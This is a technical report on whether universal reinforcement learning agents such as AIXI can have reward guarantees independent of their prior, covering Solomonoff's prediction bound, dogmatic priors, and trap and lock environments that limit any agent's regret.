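# Reward guarantees for universal reinforcement learning agents that do not depend on the prior

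## What is a universal agent, and what would a guarantee without a prior be?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that can act in any environment that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each of these environments. It updates the weights from experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the current weights. The model places no limit on computing time, so it is useful for studying ideal learning and decision-making but not as a design for a working program.

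A reward guarantee is a theorem about how much reward a universal agent collects in the environment it actually faces. Such theorems are hard to get because the agent receives its prior before it observes anything, and two agents that differ only in their priors can behave quite differently in the same environment. This report is about whether a theorem can guarantee good reward regardless of the prior.

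### Agents, environments and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on the history and the action just taken. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a robot as an example. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations are camera and sensor readings, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

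These environments are far more general than those in most reinforcement learning theory, which usually makes three simplifying assumptions. The Markov property means that the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Full observability means that the agent can see everything relevant to its decision and needs no memory. Ergodicity means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Leike drops all three. A shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing at home, so the world is only partly observable. Ergodicity holds in a video game that restarts after a defeat, but not for a robot that can destroy itself by driving off a cliff.

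Without these assumptions, an agent cannot learn as standard algorithms do, by visiting the same state many times and averaging what happens. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that when whole histories serve as states, every state occurs at most once in the agent's life. The agent can therefore learn only through hypotheses that connect one history with another.

Some assumptions remain. The sets of possible actions and percepts (a percept is an observation with its reward) are finite. The agent is also separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. This separation is accurate for a chess program, but less so for a robot whose computer is part of its environment.

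Over an infinite future the sum of rewards can be infinite, so the theory weights them. A discount function assigns to each time step t a weight γₜ ≥ 0 such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h of t − 1 steps is then

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

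where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the expectation when π acts in ν from h onwards. Division by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. The optimal value in ν after h is the highest value that any policy can reach from there, and under the assumptions above some policy always reaches it.

How far ahead such an agent has to look depends on the discount function. The effective horizon at step t is the number of future steps that carry all but a small share ε of the remaining weight. Because rewards never exceed 1, an agent that plans only that far misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε. With geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ for a constant γ below 1, the horizon is the same at every age, and for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it is 459 steps. With the weights γₜ = 1/t², the horizon grows in proportion to age, so an agent that ignores a tenth of the remaining weight has to look about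 9t steps ahead at step t. When it is old, such an agent can run a long experiment that would take up too much of the remaining weight for a geometric discounter of any age.

### The mixture, the universal prior and AIXI

If the agent knew the true environment μ, it could follow the optimal policy for μ. A Bayesian agent does not know μ, so it uses a countable class of candidate environments and a prior that gives each candidate ν a weight w(ν) > 0. The weighted average of all candidates is called the mixture, written ξ. The mixture is itself an environment because it assigns a probability to each percept after each history and action.

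Learning consists in reweighting. When the agent takes an action and a percept e follows, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each candidate by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that this candidate gave to e divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use this update as the core of all the Bayesian agents in their survey. Candidates that predicted e better than average gain weight and the others lose it. The results are the posterior weights, w(ν | h) after history h. They give the value of a policy in the mixture a simple form:

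V(π, ξ, h) = sum over all ν of w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

A policy is Bayes-optimal when it maximises this quantity after every history. To evaluate an action, the agent averages over the possible percepts using the mixture's probabilities, assuming that after each percept it will choose the best next action. It repeats this calculation for each step out to the horizon. The result accounts for future learning because the mixture's probabilities at later steps depend on the percepts received before them.

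The size of the class and the choice of weights turn this into a universal agent. A universal Turing machine can run every program that any other computer can run, and it serves here as a reference programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print x and halt. If we list all programs, and with them the environments they describe, the complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the complexity of its position in that list. The standard universal prior gives ν the weight 2^−K(ν), so an environment with a 10-bit description starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description with about one in a million. Simple environments get more weight than complex ones, but every environment in the class gets some. In this report, any prior that gives some weight to every environment in the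 class counts as universal, and AIXI is the policy that is optimal in the mixture of a universal prior.

The members of this class are, strictly, semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than one. The class includes them because a program may stop producing output partway, which leaves some probability unassigned, and because an algorithm can list all programs but cannot identify the ones that never stop producing output.

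The weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine changes K(ν) by at most a constant that does not depend on ν. Hutter therefore described AIXI's dependence on the machine as slight. But the interpreter can be arbitrarily long, and a constant of 1,000 bits can shrink a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

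AIXI is also incomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that no ordinary program can converge to AIXI's exact choices, although one can converge to the choices of a version whose value is within any fixed ε of the optimum. Unlimited computing power would solve this problem, but AIXI would still depend on its prior.

### Two environments and two actions

In a small example, an agent has two actions, left and right, and acts for two steps, with rewards weighted equally. Right always gives a reward of 0.5 in both candidate environments, ν₁ and ν₂. Left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in ν₁ and 0.2 in ν₂, and otherwise gives 0.

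Suppose both candidates have prior weight 0.5. The mixture then gives left a probability of 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5 of producing reward 1, so the two actions have the same expected reward on the first step. If left gives 1, the weight of ν₁ rises to 0.5 · 0.8/0.5 = 0.8, left now has an expected reward of 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68, and the agent repeats it. If left gives 0, the weight of ν₁ falls to 0.2, left has an expected reward of 0.32, and the agent switches to right, which has an expected reward of 0.5. Starting with left therefore has an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.68 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 1.09 over the two steps. Starting with right has an expected total of 1.00, since right behaves the same in both environments and leaves the weights unchanged. The Bayes-optimal agent goes left first because the information it gains helps it choose the second action.

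If the prior weight of ν₁ is instead 0.2, the expected reward of left on the first step is only 0.32, and no outcome would raise left's expected reward on the second step above the 0.5 that right gives. Starting with left therefore has a total expected reward of 0.82, compared with 1.00 for going right twice, so the agent goes right both times and learns nothing.

If ν₁ is the true environment, the best policy goes left twice and has an expected total reward of 1.60. The agent with equal weights has an expected total of 1.54, and the agent with the lower weight has 1.00. Both agents are Bayes-optimal and gave the true environment a positive weight.

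A longer life would make trying left worthwhile at a weight of 0.2 as well, but it does not remove the problem. With an infinite life and geometric discounting, trying left once loses an expected 0.3 in ν₂ and can gain at most 0.3 per step from then on in ν₁. The agent therefore never tries left if the weight of ν₁ is less than (1 − γ) times the weight of ν₂. For γ = 0.99, a ratio of 1 to 200 is small enough. Such an agent always goes right, its weights never change, and in ν₁ it forgoes an expected 0.3 at every step.

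### Regret and realisability

The shortfall in the example is called regret. The regret after m steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment over those steps, minus the agent's own expected total. Rewards are undiscounted and counted from the first step. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. The agent that goes right forever has linear regret.

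Value gives a less strict measure than regret, because we can compare the agent's value with the optimal value from its current history. The two measures differ when the agent falls into a trap, a situation that permanently lowers the reward it can still obtain. Suppose that the wrong action on the first step leads to reward 0 forever, and the right one to reward 1 forever. After the wrong action, the agent's value is optimal, since the best obtainable value is 0, but its regret grows by 1 at every step. A theorem about one quantity therefore need not imply anything about the other.

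Nearly every positive result in the field assumes that the true environment has positive weight in the agent's prior. This assumption is called realisability, or a grain of truth in game theory. Without it, the posterior may have no correct environment to converge on. The assumption is strong for a small class of environments, but Leike and Hutter call it rather weak for the class of all computable environments, which includes the whole physical world if physics is computable. The exceptions are environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the class, because AIXI is incomputable. Recent work still relies on a grain of truth. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves under such a condition that a new agent comes within ε of optimal behaviour in the limit.

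A guarantee without a prior still requires the true environment to be among the candidates, but it must not depend on how the prior spreads its weight over them.

### Three grades of guarantee

AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but this is not a guarantee without a prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and they add that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Because the average uses AIXI's own prior, changing the prior changes both the agent and the standard used to judge it. In the example above, each agent was the best possible on average by its own weights, yet one lost ten times as much as the other in ν₁. The optimality claim therefore stays true whichever prior is chosen, and it gives no information about reward in the true environment.

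Prior-free guarantees come in three grades, and the rest of the report uses the following names for them.

A *weight bound* is an upper limit on the agent's total loss that depends on the prior only through w(μ), the weight of the true environment μ. It is typically a constant times ln(1/w(μ)). The logarithm is about 0.7 when the weight is one half and 13.8 when it is one in a million. With the standard universal prior it equals K(μ) · ln 2, so switching to a machine on which μ takes 1,000 more bits to describe adds about 693. The bound can be large, but it is finite for every prior that gives μ positive weight, however the remaining weight is divided among the false environments. Sequence prediction has a weight bound, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Reward does not, at least for Bayes-optimal agents. In the two-environment example, the agent that goes right forever has no finite limit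 on its loss, even though w(μ) is positive.

An *every-prior limit* is a guarantee that some measure of the agent's shortfall goes to zero over time, for every prior that gives positive weight to all environments in the class. It doesn't specify how long this takes, so one prior may lead to good behaviour after a hundred steps and another after a billion. A weight bound on the sum of all future shortfalls would imply such a limit, because a sum of non-negative terms can stay finite only if the terms go to zero. The limit does not imply such a bound, because shortfalls can go to zero so slowly that their sum is infinite.

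A *worst-case bound* applies to an agent that uses no prior. It guarantees that the agent's loss stays below a given number in every environment of a given class. Leike cites an example by Peter Auer and colleagues for Markov environments with finitely many states. With S states and A possible actions, the regret after t steps is at most of the order of d · S · √(A · t), up to logarithmic factors. The factor d, called the diameter, is the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. The bound depends on the structure of the class and not on any belief about the environment. If the environment contains a trap, there is no way back from some state, so d is infinite and the bound no longer limits the regret. The same happens if the number of states is infinite, as it is when states are whole histories.

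The three grades fail in different ways. A weight bound can be too large to be useful when the prior gives the true environment little weight, an every-prior limit may not take effect within any practical length of time, and a worst-case bound may exist only for classes of environments too narrow to count as universal.

### From a parameter-free theory to the negative results

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, combines sequential decision theory, which gives the best policy for a known environment, with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts well in an unknown one. It uses the universal mixture in place of the unknown environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the result a "parameter-free theory" and argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Hutter's main claim was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", by which he meant that no other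 program could learn or solve tasks significantly faster.

The mixture's predictions converge to those of the true environment along the history that actually occurs. This made it reasonable to expect that an agent planning with the mixture would come to act like the optimal agent, which knows the true environment, and, by analogy with prediction, that it would do so about as fast as possible. But convergence along the actual history is not enough, because to choose well the agent also needs to know what would have followed from the actions it does not take. An agent that always goes right predicts perfectly what happens when it goes right, but has no useful predictions about going left. Hutter saw part of the difficulty. In the same work he conceded that bounds like those for prediction "can hold for no active agent", and that no universal agent can in general reach the optimal average reward.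 He concluded that the theory would have to settle for weaker standards.

Two negative results then removed most of the remaining hope for AIXI itself. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not become optimal in the limit in all computable environments, which Aslanides and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that the universal prior can actively harm AIXI's performance. Their best-known example, the dogmatic prior, gives high weight to environments that punish any departure from an arbitrary policy with zero reward forever, so AIXI sticks to that policy. Priors and machines of this sort satisfy the formal definition of universality, so the choice of prior, whose effect had looked slight in 2003, can determine everything the agent does. Leike concluded in his thesis that AIXI had no known nontrivial optimality property that was independent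 of the prior, and that one should regard it as a relative theory of intelligence.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free", though it adds that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general. The description fits AIXI's definition, which leaves only the machine and the discounting to choose, but it is misleading about AIXI's behaviour.

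The results of 2010 and 2015 concern Bayes-optimal agents, but an agent can hold a universal prior without being Bayes-optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an added exploration component can alleviate AIXI's failure to become optimal in the limit. The central question is therefore whether any agent, not just AIXI, can have a weight bound, an every-prior limit or a worst-case bound on reward in the class of all computable environments. Where the answer is no, the next question is which restriction on the environments, outside help or weaker standard of success would restore a guarantee.

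## Why does prediction have a guarantee that survives a change of prior?

A sequence predictor sees symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. It takes no actions, so it cannot affect the sequence. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, in this setting, a Bayesian mixture over all computable sources has a weight bound. The proof is short and shows what is lost when the predictor becomes an agent that acts for reward.

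### Solomonoff's bound

Let μ be the true source, and write μ(x) for the probability that its sequence begins with the finite string x. The mixture gives the same string the probability ξ(x), which is the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all candidate sources ν. No term in this sum is negative, and one of the terms is w(μ) · μ(x). Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x.

The technical name for this property is dominance, and the proof uses no other fact about the prior. Rearranging the inequality and taking logarithms gives

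ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)),

however long x is. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per symbol. The expected value of each term under μ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities for that step and the mixture's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. The expected sum of the divergences is thus at most ln(1/w(μ)) over any number of steps.

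It remains to turn divergences into prediction errors. Take the difference between the true probability and the mixture's probability for each possible next symbol, square it, and add up the squares. The result is never larger than the divergence for that step, so

total expected squared error over all steps ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

For the standard universal prior, the right-hand side is K(μ) · ln 2. Hutter states the bound for binary sequences with an extra factor of one half, because he counts only the error in the probability of a 0 and leaves out the equal error in the probability of a 1.

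If the shortest description of the source has 100 bits, the total is at most about 69. Whenever the mixture misjudges the probability of the next bit by 0.1 or more, the squared errors for 0 and 1 add up to at least 0.02, so on average this can happen on at most about 3,500 steps of an endless sequence. Because the total is finite, the error also goes to zero with probability 1, but the bound does not limit how late errors can come. Leike notes that even on a computable sequence, the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

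False candidates cannot push the total squared error above the limit set by the true source's prior weight. Suppose the true source produces only ones and has a prior weight of 0.001, while a fair coin has the other 0.999. At first the mixture gives a one a probability of about one half. Each observed one halves the coin's weight relative to the true source's, so the two weights are about equal after ten ones, and the true source has more than 99.9 percent after twenty. The squared errors add up to about 4.5, within the limit of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. The same limit would hold if the 0.999 were spread over a million other sources, because a source can distort the mixture's predictions only by giving high probability to symbols that do not occur, and it loses weight whenever those symbols fail to occur.

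Suppose the true sequence is deterministic and a predictor always names the more probable bit under the mixture. Each wrong guess means that the mixture gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so ξ(x) falls by at least half. Since ξ(x) can never fall below w(μ), the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) mistakes, or at most 100 for a source of 100 bits.

### Changing the machine

Changing the universal machine adds at most the length of an interpreter, or compiler, to any Kolmogorov complexity, a result known as the invariance theorem. If the new machine needs a 50-bit compiler to run the old machine's programs, a source with a complexity of 100 bits on the old machine has a complexity of at most 150 bits on the new one. The limit on the total squared error rises from about 69 to about 104, and the limit on wrong guesses from 100 to 150. These increases do not grow with the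 length of the sequence.

The prior also does not have to come from a machine. Dominance holds for any prior with w(μ) > 0, so Solomonoff's result gives a bound on prediction error that depends on w(μ), as well as convergence in the limit for every such prior.

No single number works for all machines, however, because a compiler can be arbitrarily long. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m steps. Leike writes in his thesis that the constant can rule out any machine-independent guarantee for finite time, but that the mixture still succeeds in the limit, even with a terrible machine.

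### Decisions that leave the sequence alone

Good predictions also lead to good decisions, provided that the decisions do not influence what happens next. Suppose each decision brings a loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the decision and the next symbol. Compare a decision-maker that uses the mixture with one that knows μ, and let L be the expected total loss of the informed one. Hutter gives the bound

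extra loss ≤ 2 · K(μ) · ln 2 + 2 · √(L · K(μ) · ln 2).

If the informed decision-maker loses 10,000 in total over 100,000 decisions and K(μ) is 100, the other loses at most about 1,804 more. With the 50-bit compiler, this bound rises to about 2,247. In either case, the extra loss per decision goes to zero, since L grows no faster than the number of decisions.

The square root is often too pessimistic. Leike shows that for binary sequences it matters only when the true probabilities can come arbitrarily close to one half. If they always stay at least ε away from one half, the expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε, however long the sequence. For w(μ) = 2^-100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 693.

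*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls such settings passive and gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. Someone who takes the sunglasses and gets wet knows what the loss would have been with the umbrella. In a passive setting, the next symbol reveals the loss of every possible decision. A doctor's choice of treatment, however, changes what happens to the patient, and the doctor never sees the outcome of the alternative. The article describes the known convergence results for such reactive settings as much weaker.

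### What an acting agent learns about its own policy

Part of the argument carries over to agents. A fixed policy π and an environment ν together determine a probability for every history, which is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The policy's factors are the same for every candidate environment, so the mixture's probability for a history is still at least w(μ) times the true one. AIXI's predictions of its own percepts therefore have the same weight bound as a passive predictor's. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof.

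An agent that plans needs accurate predictions far beyond the next step, and small one-step errors can add up over a long horizon. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on merging of opinions covers the whole future. It requires that every event with probability 0 under ξ also has probability 0 under μ, which dominance ensures. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities of any future event under μ and ξ goes to zero as the history grows. This includes events that no finite record could settle, such as Leike's example that all ravens are black. If that hypothesis is true, its probability under the mixture goes to 1, even though the observer has only ever seen finitely many ravens.

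The consequence for agents is on-policy value convergence, which Leike and Hutter credit to Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence. Discounted future reward, scaled as before, is a number between 0 and 1. If two distributions over futures never differ by more than δ on the probability of any event, they cannot differ by more than δ on the expected value of such a number. Hence, with probability 1,

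V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as h grows along the history that π actually produces in μ. When π is AIXI's own policy, this means that AIXI learns how much reward it is going to get. The result is an every-prior limit, but one on the accuracy of a forecast and not on the reward itself. An agent that correctly expects a value of 0.5 may be in an environment where another policy would get 0.8.

The convergence does not extend to other policies, because the theorem's probabilities are over the histories that π and μ produce together. If π never goes left, every history that contains a left move has probability 0, so errors in predicting what follows that move do not count. The theorem also holds for a policy that does go left, but it then applies to the histories that policy would have produced.

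The remaining error can be large. In the earlier example with weights of 1 to 200, the agent that always goes right correctly predicts from the start that going right gives a reward of 0.5 per step. But it expects going left to give about 0.203 per step, when the true value in ν₁ is 0.8.

Hutter looked for a condition under which the guarantee for prediction would extend to choosing actions. He called an environment uniform if the mixture's error about every alternative action is at most a constant times its error about the action taken. In a uniform environment, learning about one action means learning about all of them, and he stated that with a bounded horizon the share of AIXI's wrong choices, weighted by how much reward they lose, goes to zero. He added that some relevant environments are not uniform. The two-action example is not, because the error about right is zero and the error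 about left is not.

### Why the best policy does not carry over

One might still hope that changing the prior would cost an agent only a constant, as it does for a predictor. Suppose that one mixture, ξ′, gives every history at least c times the probability that another mixture, ξ, gives it. Value is a weighted sum of rewards, and rewards are never negative, so from the first step

V(π, ξ′) ≥ c · V(π, ξ) for every policy π.

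Any two universal mixtures built from machines dominate each other in this way, with constants that depend on the lengths of the compilers. With a 50-bit compiler in each direction, both constants are 2⁻⁵⁰. Let π′ be the best policy in ξ′. Its value in ξ′ is at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times the best value in ξ, because the best policy for ξ would achieve that much in ξ′. The value of π′ in ξ is in turn at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times its value in ξ′. Dominance therefore guarantees almost nothing, only that π′ achieves at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the best value in ξ.

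The same 50 bits add only about 35 to the limit on a predictor's total squared error, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the constant. This amount is added once, to a total over an unlimited number of steps. For values, the constant multiplies a number that is at most 1, so the guarantee is that every policy keeps at least a tiny fraction of its value. That guarantee also doesn't determine how the policies rank, and the agent's choice depends only on their ranking.

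This is not just a weakness of the proof, as a construction by Leike and Hutter shows. Let a be the first action of the policy that is best in ξ. Define an environment ν in which a leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. Now form a new mixture from 99 percent ν and 1 percent ξ:

ξ′ = 0.99 · ν + 0.01 · ξ.

Every candidate environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture, and it dominates ξ with c = 0.01. The policy that is best in ξ gets no reward in ν, so its value in ξ′ is exactly 0.01 times its value in ξ, which is at most 0.01. Any policy with a different first action has a value of at least 0.99 in ξ′. The inequality holds, but the best policy in ξ is close to the worst in ξ′. For a predictor, a hundredfold loss of weight would raise the limit on total squared error by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

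In this construction the agent stays the same and the mixture that evaluates it changes. Leike and Hutter also prove the reverse, using the dogmatic prior: for any universal mixture ξ, there is another whose best policy has a value in ξ arbitrarily close to the lowest any policy can get. AIXI's reward therefore can have no invariance theorem like the one for prediction.

Prediction keeps its guarantee under a change of prior because a wrong prediction adds at most 1 to the total loss, and the false candidates behind it immediately lose weight. A wrong action, however, can forfeit all later reward before the agent sees the evidence against it. If the mistake is to avoid a good action, the agent may never see that evidence.

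### An agent that looks one step ahead

AIXI keeps a prediction guarantee in one special case. The task is to predict a computable binary sequence. At each step, the agent guesses the next bit and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Hutter proved that if AIXI has a horizon of one step, so that it maximises only the next reward, it makes a finite number of wrong guesses, at most of the order of 2^K(μ).

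Prediction has such a guarantee because the agent tests every belief that misleads it. Let each candidate environment's current weight be its prior weight times the probability it gave to the history so far. These weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true environment μ always contributes w(μ). Before each guess, the part of the total assigned to reward 1 for the correct bit is therefore at least w(μ). The agent picks the wrong bit only if at least as much of the total is assigned to reward 1 for that bit. The reward is then 0, which permanently removes that part. Each mistake thus removes at least w(μ) from the total, so the agent makes at most 1/w(μ) mistakes.

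This weight bound is very weak. For 100 bits it allows about 10³⁰ mistakes, while a passive predictor makes at most 100. AIXI's class also contains environments in which both guesses are wrong. A failed guess of 0 therefore does not show that 1 would have been correct, and a mistake may remove less than half of the total weight. Hutter suspected, but did not prove, that a bound proportional to K(μ) holds here too.

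The short horizon is essential because, as Leike and Hutter explain, a threat to later rewards cannot deter an agent that cares only about the next one. With a longer horizon, a bad prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

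## How much reward can any agent guarantee if nothing is assumed about the environment?

A mistake that forfeits all later reward would hurt any agent that made it, not just AIXI. No agent can guarantee any fixed share of the available reward in every computable environment, even if it chooses at random, has unlimited computing power, or uses no prior. A few very simple environments are enough to prove this.

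Regret is easier to compare between examples if it uses the same scale as value. Let scaled regret be the optimal value minus the agent's value, both measured from the first step. It is 0 for an optimal agent and 1 for an agent that gets no reward when the optimal value is 1. If only the first m rewards count, and count equally, scaled regret is the regret after m steps divided by m.

### Heaven and hell

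An agent must open one of two unmarked doors. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other leads to hell, where it is always 0. The agent can never leave either. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) uses the doors to illustrate a pair of environments from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000), the paper that introduced AIXI. Heaven is behind the left door in one environment and the right door in the other, and the agent cannot tell the environments apart until it has chosen.

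Suppose a policy opens the left door with probability p. If heaven is on the left, the policy misses it with probability 1 − p, so its scaled regret is 1 − p. In the twin environment its scaled regret is p. The two add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The agent's actions after the first step make no difference, so this holds for every policy. Tossing a fair coin gives a scaled regret of exactly 1/2 in both environments, while always opening the same door gives 0 in one and 1 in the other.

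A Bayes-optimal agent opens the door that its prior favours. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, its scaled regret is 0 in the environment with the higher weight and 1 in the other. In the worst case it does worse than an agent that flips a coin, even though the true environment has almost half the prior weight.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, reach the same limit by averaging over two cases. If heaven is equally likely to be behind either door, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 after T steps, so its expected regret in the worse case is also at least T/2. They point out that this is true even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which door is which.

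Programs of a few lines, differing only in the position of heaven, can compute both environments. In one of them the agent's total regret after m steps is at least m/2. No agent can therefore satisfy a weight bound on regret, because the regret grows without limit while w(μ) stays fixed, and no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every computable environment. Leike uses the pair to show that general reinforcement learning is not learnable in this sense, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stresses that the problem already arises for a finite class of environments.

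Caution does not solve the problem. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains, an untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried action leads either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever. The agent has a scaled regret of 0.5 if it never tries the new action and the action is good, or if it tries it at once and the action is bad. Waiting only shifts regret from one case to the other. If the agent tries the action when a share d of the total discount weight remains, its scaled regret is 0.5 · (1 − d) if the action is good and 0.5 · d if it is bad. These add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more.

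Hutter thought it unfair to count m lost rewards against an agent for a single choice that it had no information to make. He proposed counting the choice of the wrong door as one wrong decision and comparing all later decisions with the best ones still available. An agent in hell then makes no further mistakes, which is also true when value is measured from the current history.

It is also unclear how an agent should make such a choice. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls this a big open question because the real world is full of traps, most notably death. Tossing a coin minimises the worst-case regret for the two doors, but for longer choices the policy that minimises it does hardly any better than others.

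### A lock with one attempt

A lock with k keys and a code of m key presses can replace the doors. The agent can enter only one sequence. While it types, its reward is 0 and its observations don't depend on the code. Afterward, the reward is 1 forever if the sequence is correct and 0 forever otherwise. Each of the k^m possible codes defines a different environment.

Since the agent learns nothing about the code while typing, its policy enters each sequence with a probability that is the same in all of these environments. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one sequence has a probability of k^−m or less. If that sequence is the code, the agent gets at most a share k^−m of the reward that it could have obtained. As a share of the obtainable reward, its worst-case regret is therefore at least

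1 − k^−m.

Typing at random achieves this limit exactly. With two keys and a code of length 1, the lock is the heaven-and-hell pair and the limit is 1/2. The limit is 0.9999 for a four-digit code on a ten-digit keypad, and about 0.999999 for a code of 20 binary digits.

Because m can be any number, the limit can be as close to 1 as we like. For any agent and any positive share of the obtainable reward, some lock leaves the agent with less than that share. These environments are simple. Once a program for the lock exists, specifying a code of 20 binary digits takes about 20 more bits. Knowing exactly how the lock works doesn't help the agent, because it still lacks the code and can only test one by using up its single attempt.

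### The same lock with unlimited attempts

Traps do not fully explain these results. Suppose the agent must enter a 20-digit binary code to open a lock, and a wrong code only resets the lock, so the agent can try as often as it likes. After a failed attempt, it learns only that this code was wrong. Once it enters the correct code, it receives reward 1 forever.

There are N = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 codes. An agent that tries them in a fixed order needs all N attempts if the correct code comes last. Choosing the order at random reduces the expected number to (N + 1)/2, or about 524,000, whatever the code is. No policy has a lower expected number in the worst case. To see this, suppose all codes are equally likely. Each attempt tests only one code, so a policy can find at most one code on the first attempt, at most one on the second, and so on. The average number of attempts is therefore at least (1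 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, and the worst case is at least as bad as the average.

Predicting the same 20 digits is much easier. A predictor guesses them one at a time and sees each digit after its guess. If its prior gives every code the same weight, it makes at most 20 wrong guesses. Each extra digit raises this limit by one but doubles the number of attempts the agent needs at the lock. With 40 digits, the predictor makes at most 40 wrong guesses, while the agent needs about 550 billion attempts.

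The difference comes from how much can be learned from each mistake. When the predictor guesses a digit wrongly, it can rule out half of the remaining codes, whereas a failed attempt at the lock rules out only one of a million. Hutter gives the same reason for the gap between his bounds for prediction and for AIXI with a one-step horizon.

The number of mistakes also depends on the feedback the agent gets. If the lock clicks after each correct digit and lets the agent correct a wrong digit immediately, the agent makes at most 20 wrong entries, just like the predictor. A program for the clicking lock is about as long as one for the silent lock, since the code takes 20 bits in both. Complexity alone therefore does not determine whether a lock will take 20 mistakes or half a million, so a bound that depends only on K(μ) has to allow for half a million.

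This explains Hutter's statement that no active agent can have bounds like those for prediction. An active agent can do as well as a predictor in some environments, as it does with the clicking lock, but it cannot have a bound that grows in proportion to K(μ) and holds in every computable environment.

In Hutter's example, exactly one of N actions gives reward 1 and the others give 0. A policy can try at most N − 1 different actions in its first N − 1 steps, so for every deterministic policy there is an environment in which all of these actions are wrong. The number of errors is on the order of 2^K(μ), and Hutter concluded that this is the best error bound one can expect from K(μ) alone. He also called the bound vacuous, because the lifetimes of interest are much shorter than 2^K(μ) steps. Legg gives the same example with N buttons and calls it a needle in a haystack.

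Within the class of resettable locks, a Bayes-optimal agent needs at most 1/w attempts to open a lock whose code has prior weight w. Failed attempts do not change the relative weights of the remaining codes, so the agent tries the codes in order of decreasing prior weight. Each code it tries therefore has weight at least w, and the weights add up to at most 1. The limit of 1/w attempts is as weak as the one for AIXI with a one-step horizon.

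Such a bound is of little use to an agent that discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per attempt, an agent that succeeds on attempt T has a value of 0.99^(T − 1), measured at the first attempt. Averaged over all possible codes, this is at most about 100/N, or 0.0001, while an agent that knew the code would have a value of 1. Removing the trap raises the value an agent can guarantee from about one in a million to about one in ten thousand. An agent that counts 100,000 attempts equally can guarantee more, but at most about 5 percent of the obtainable reward.

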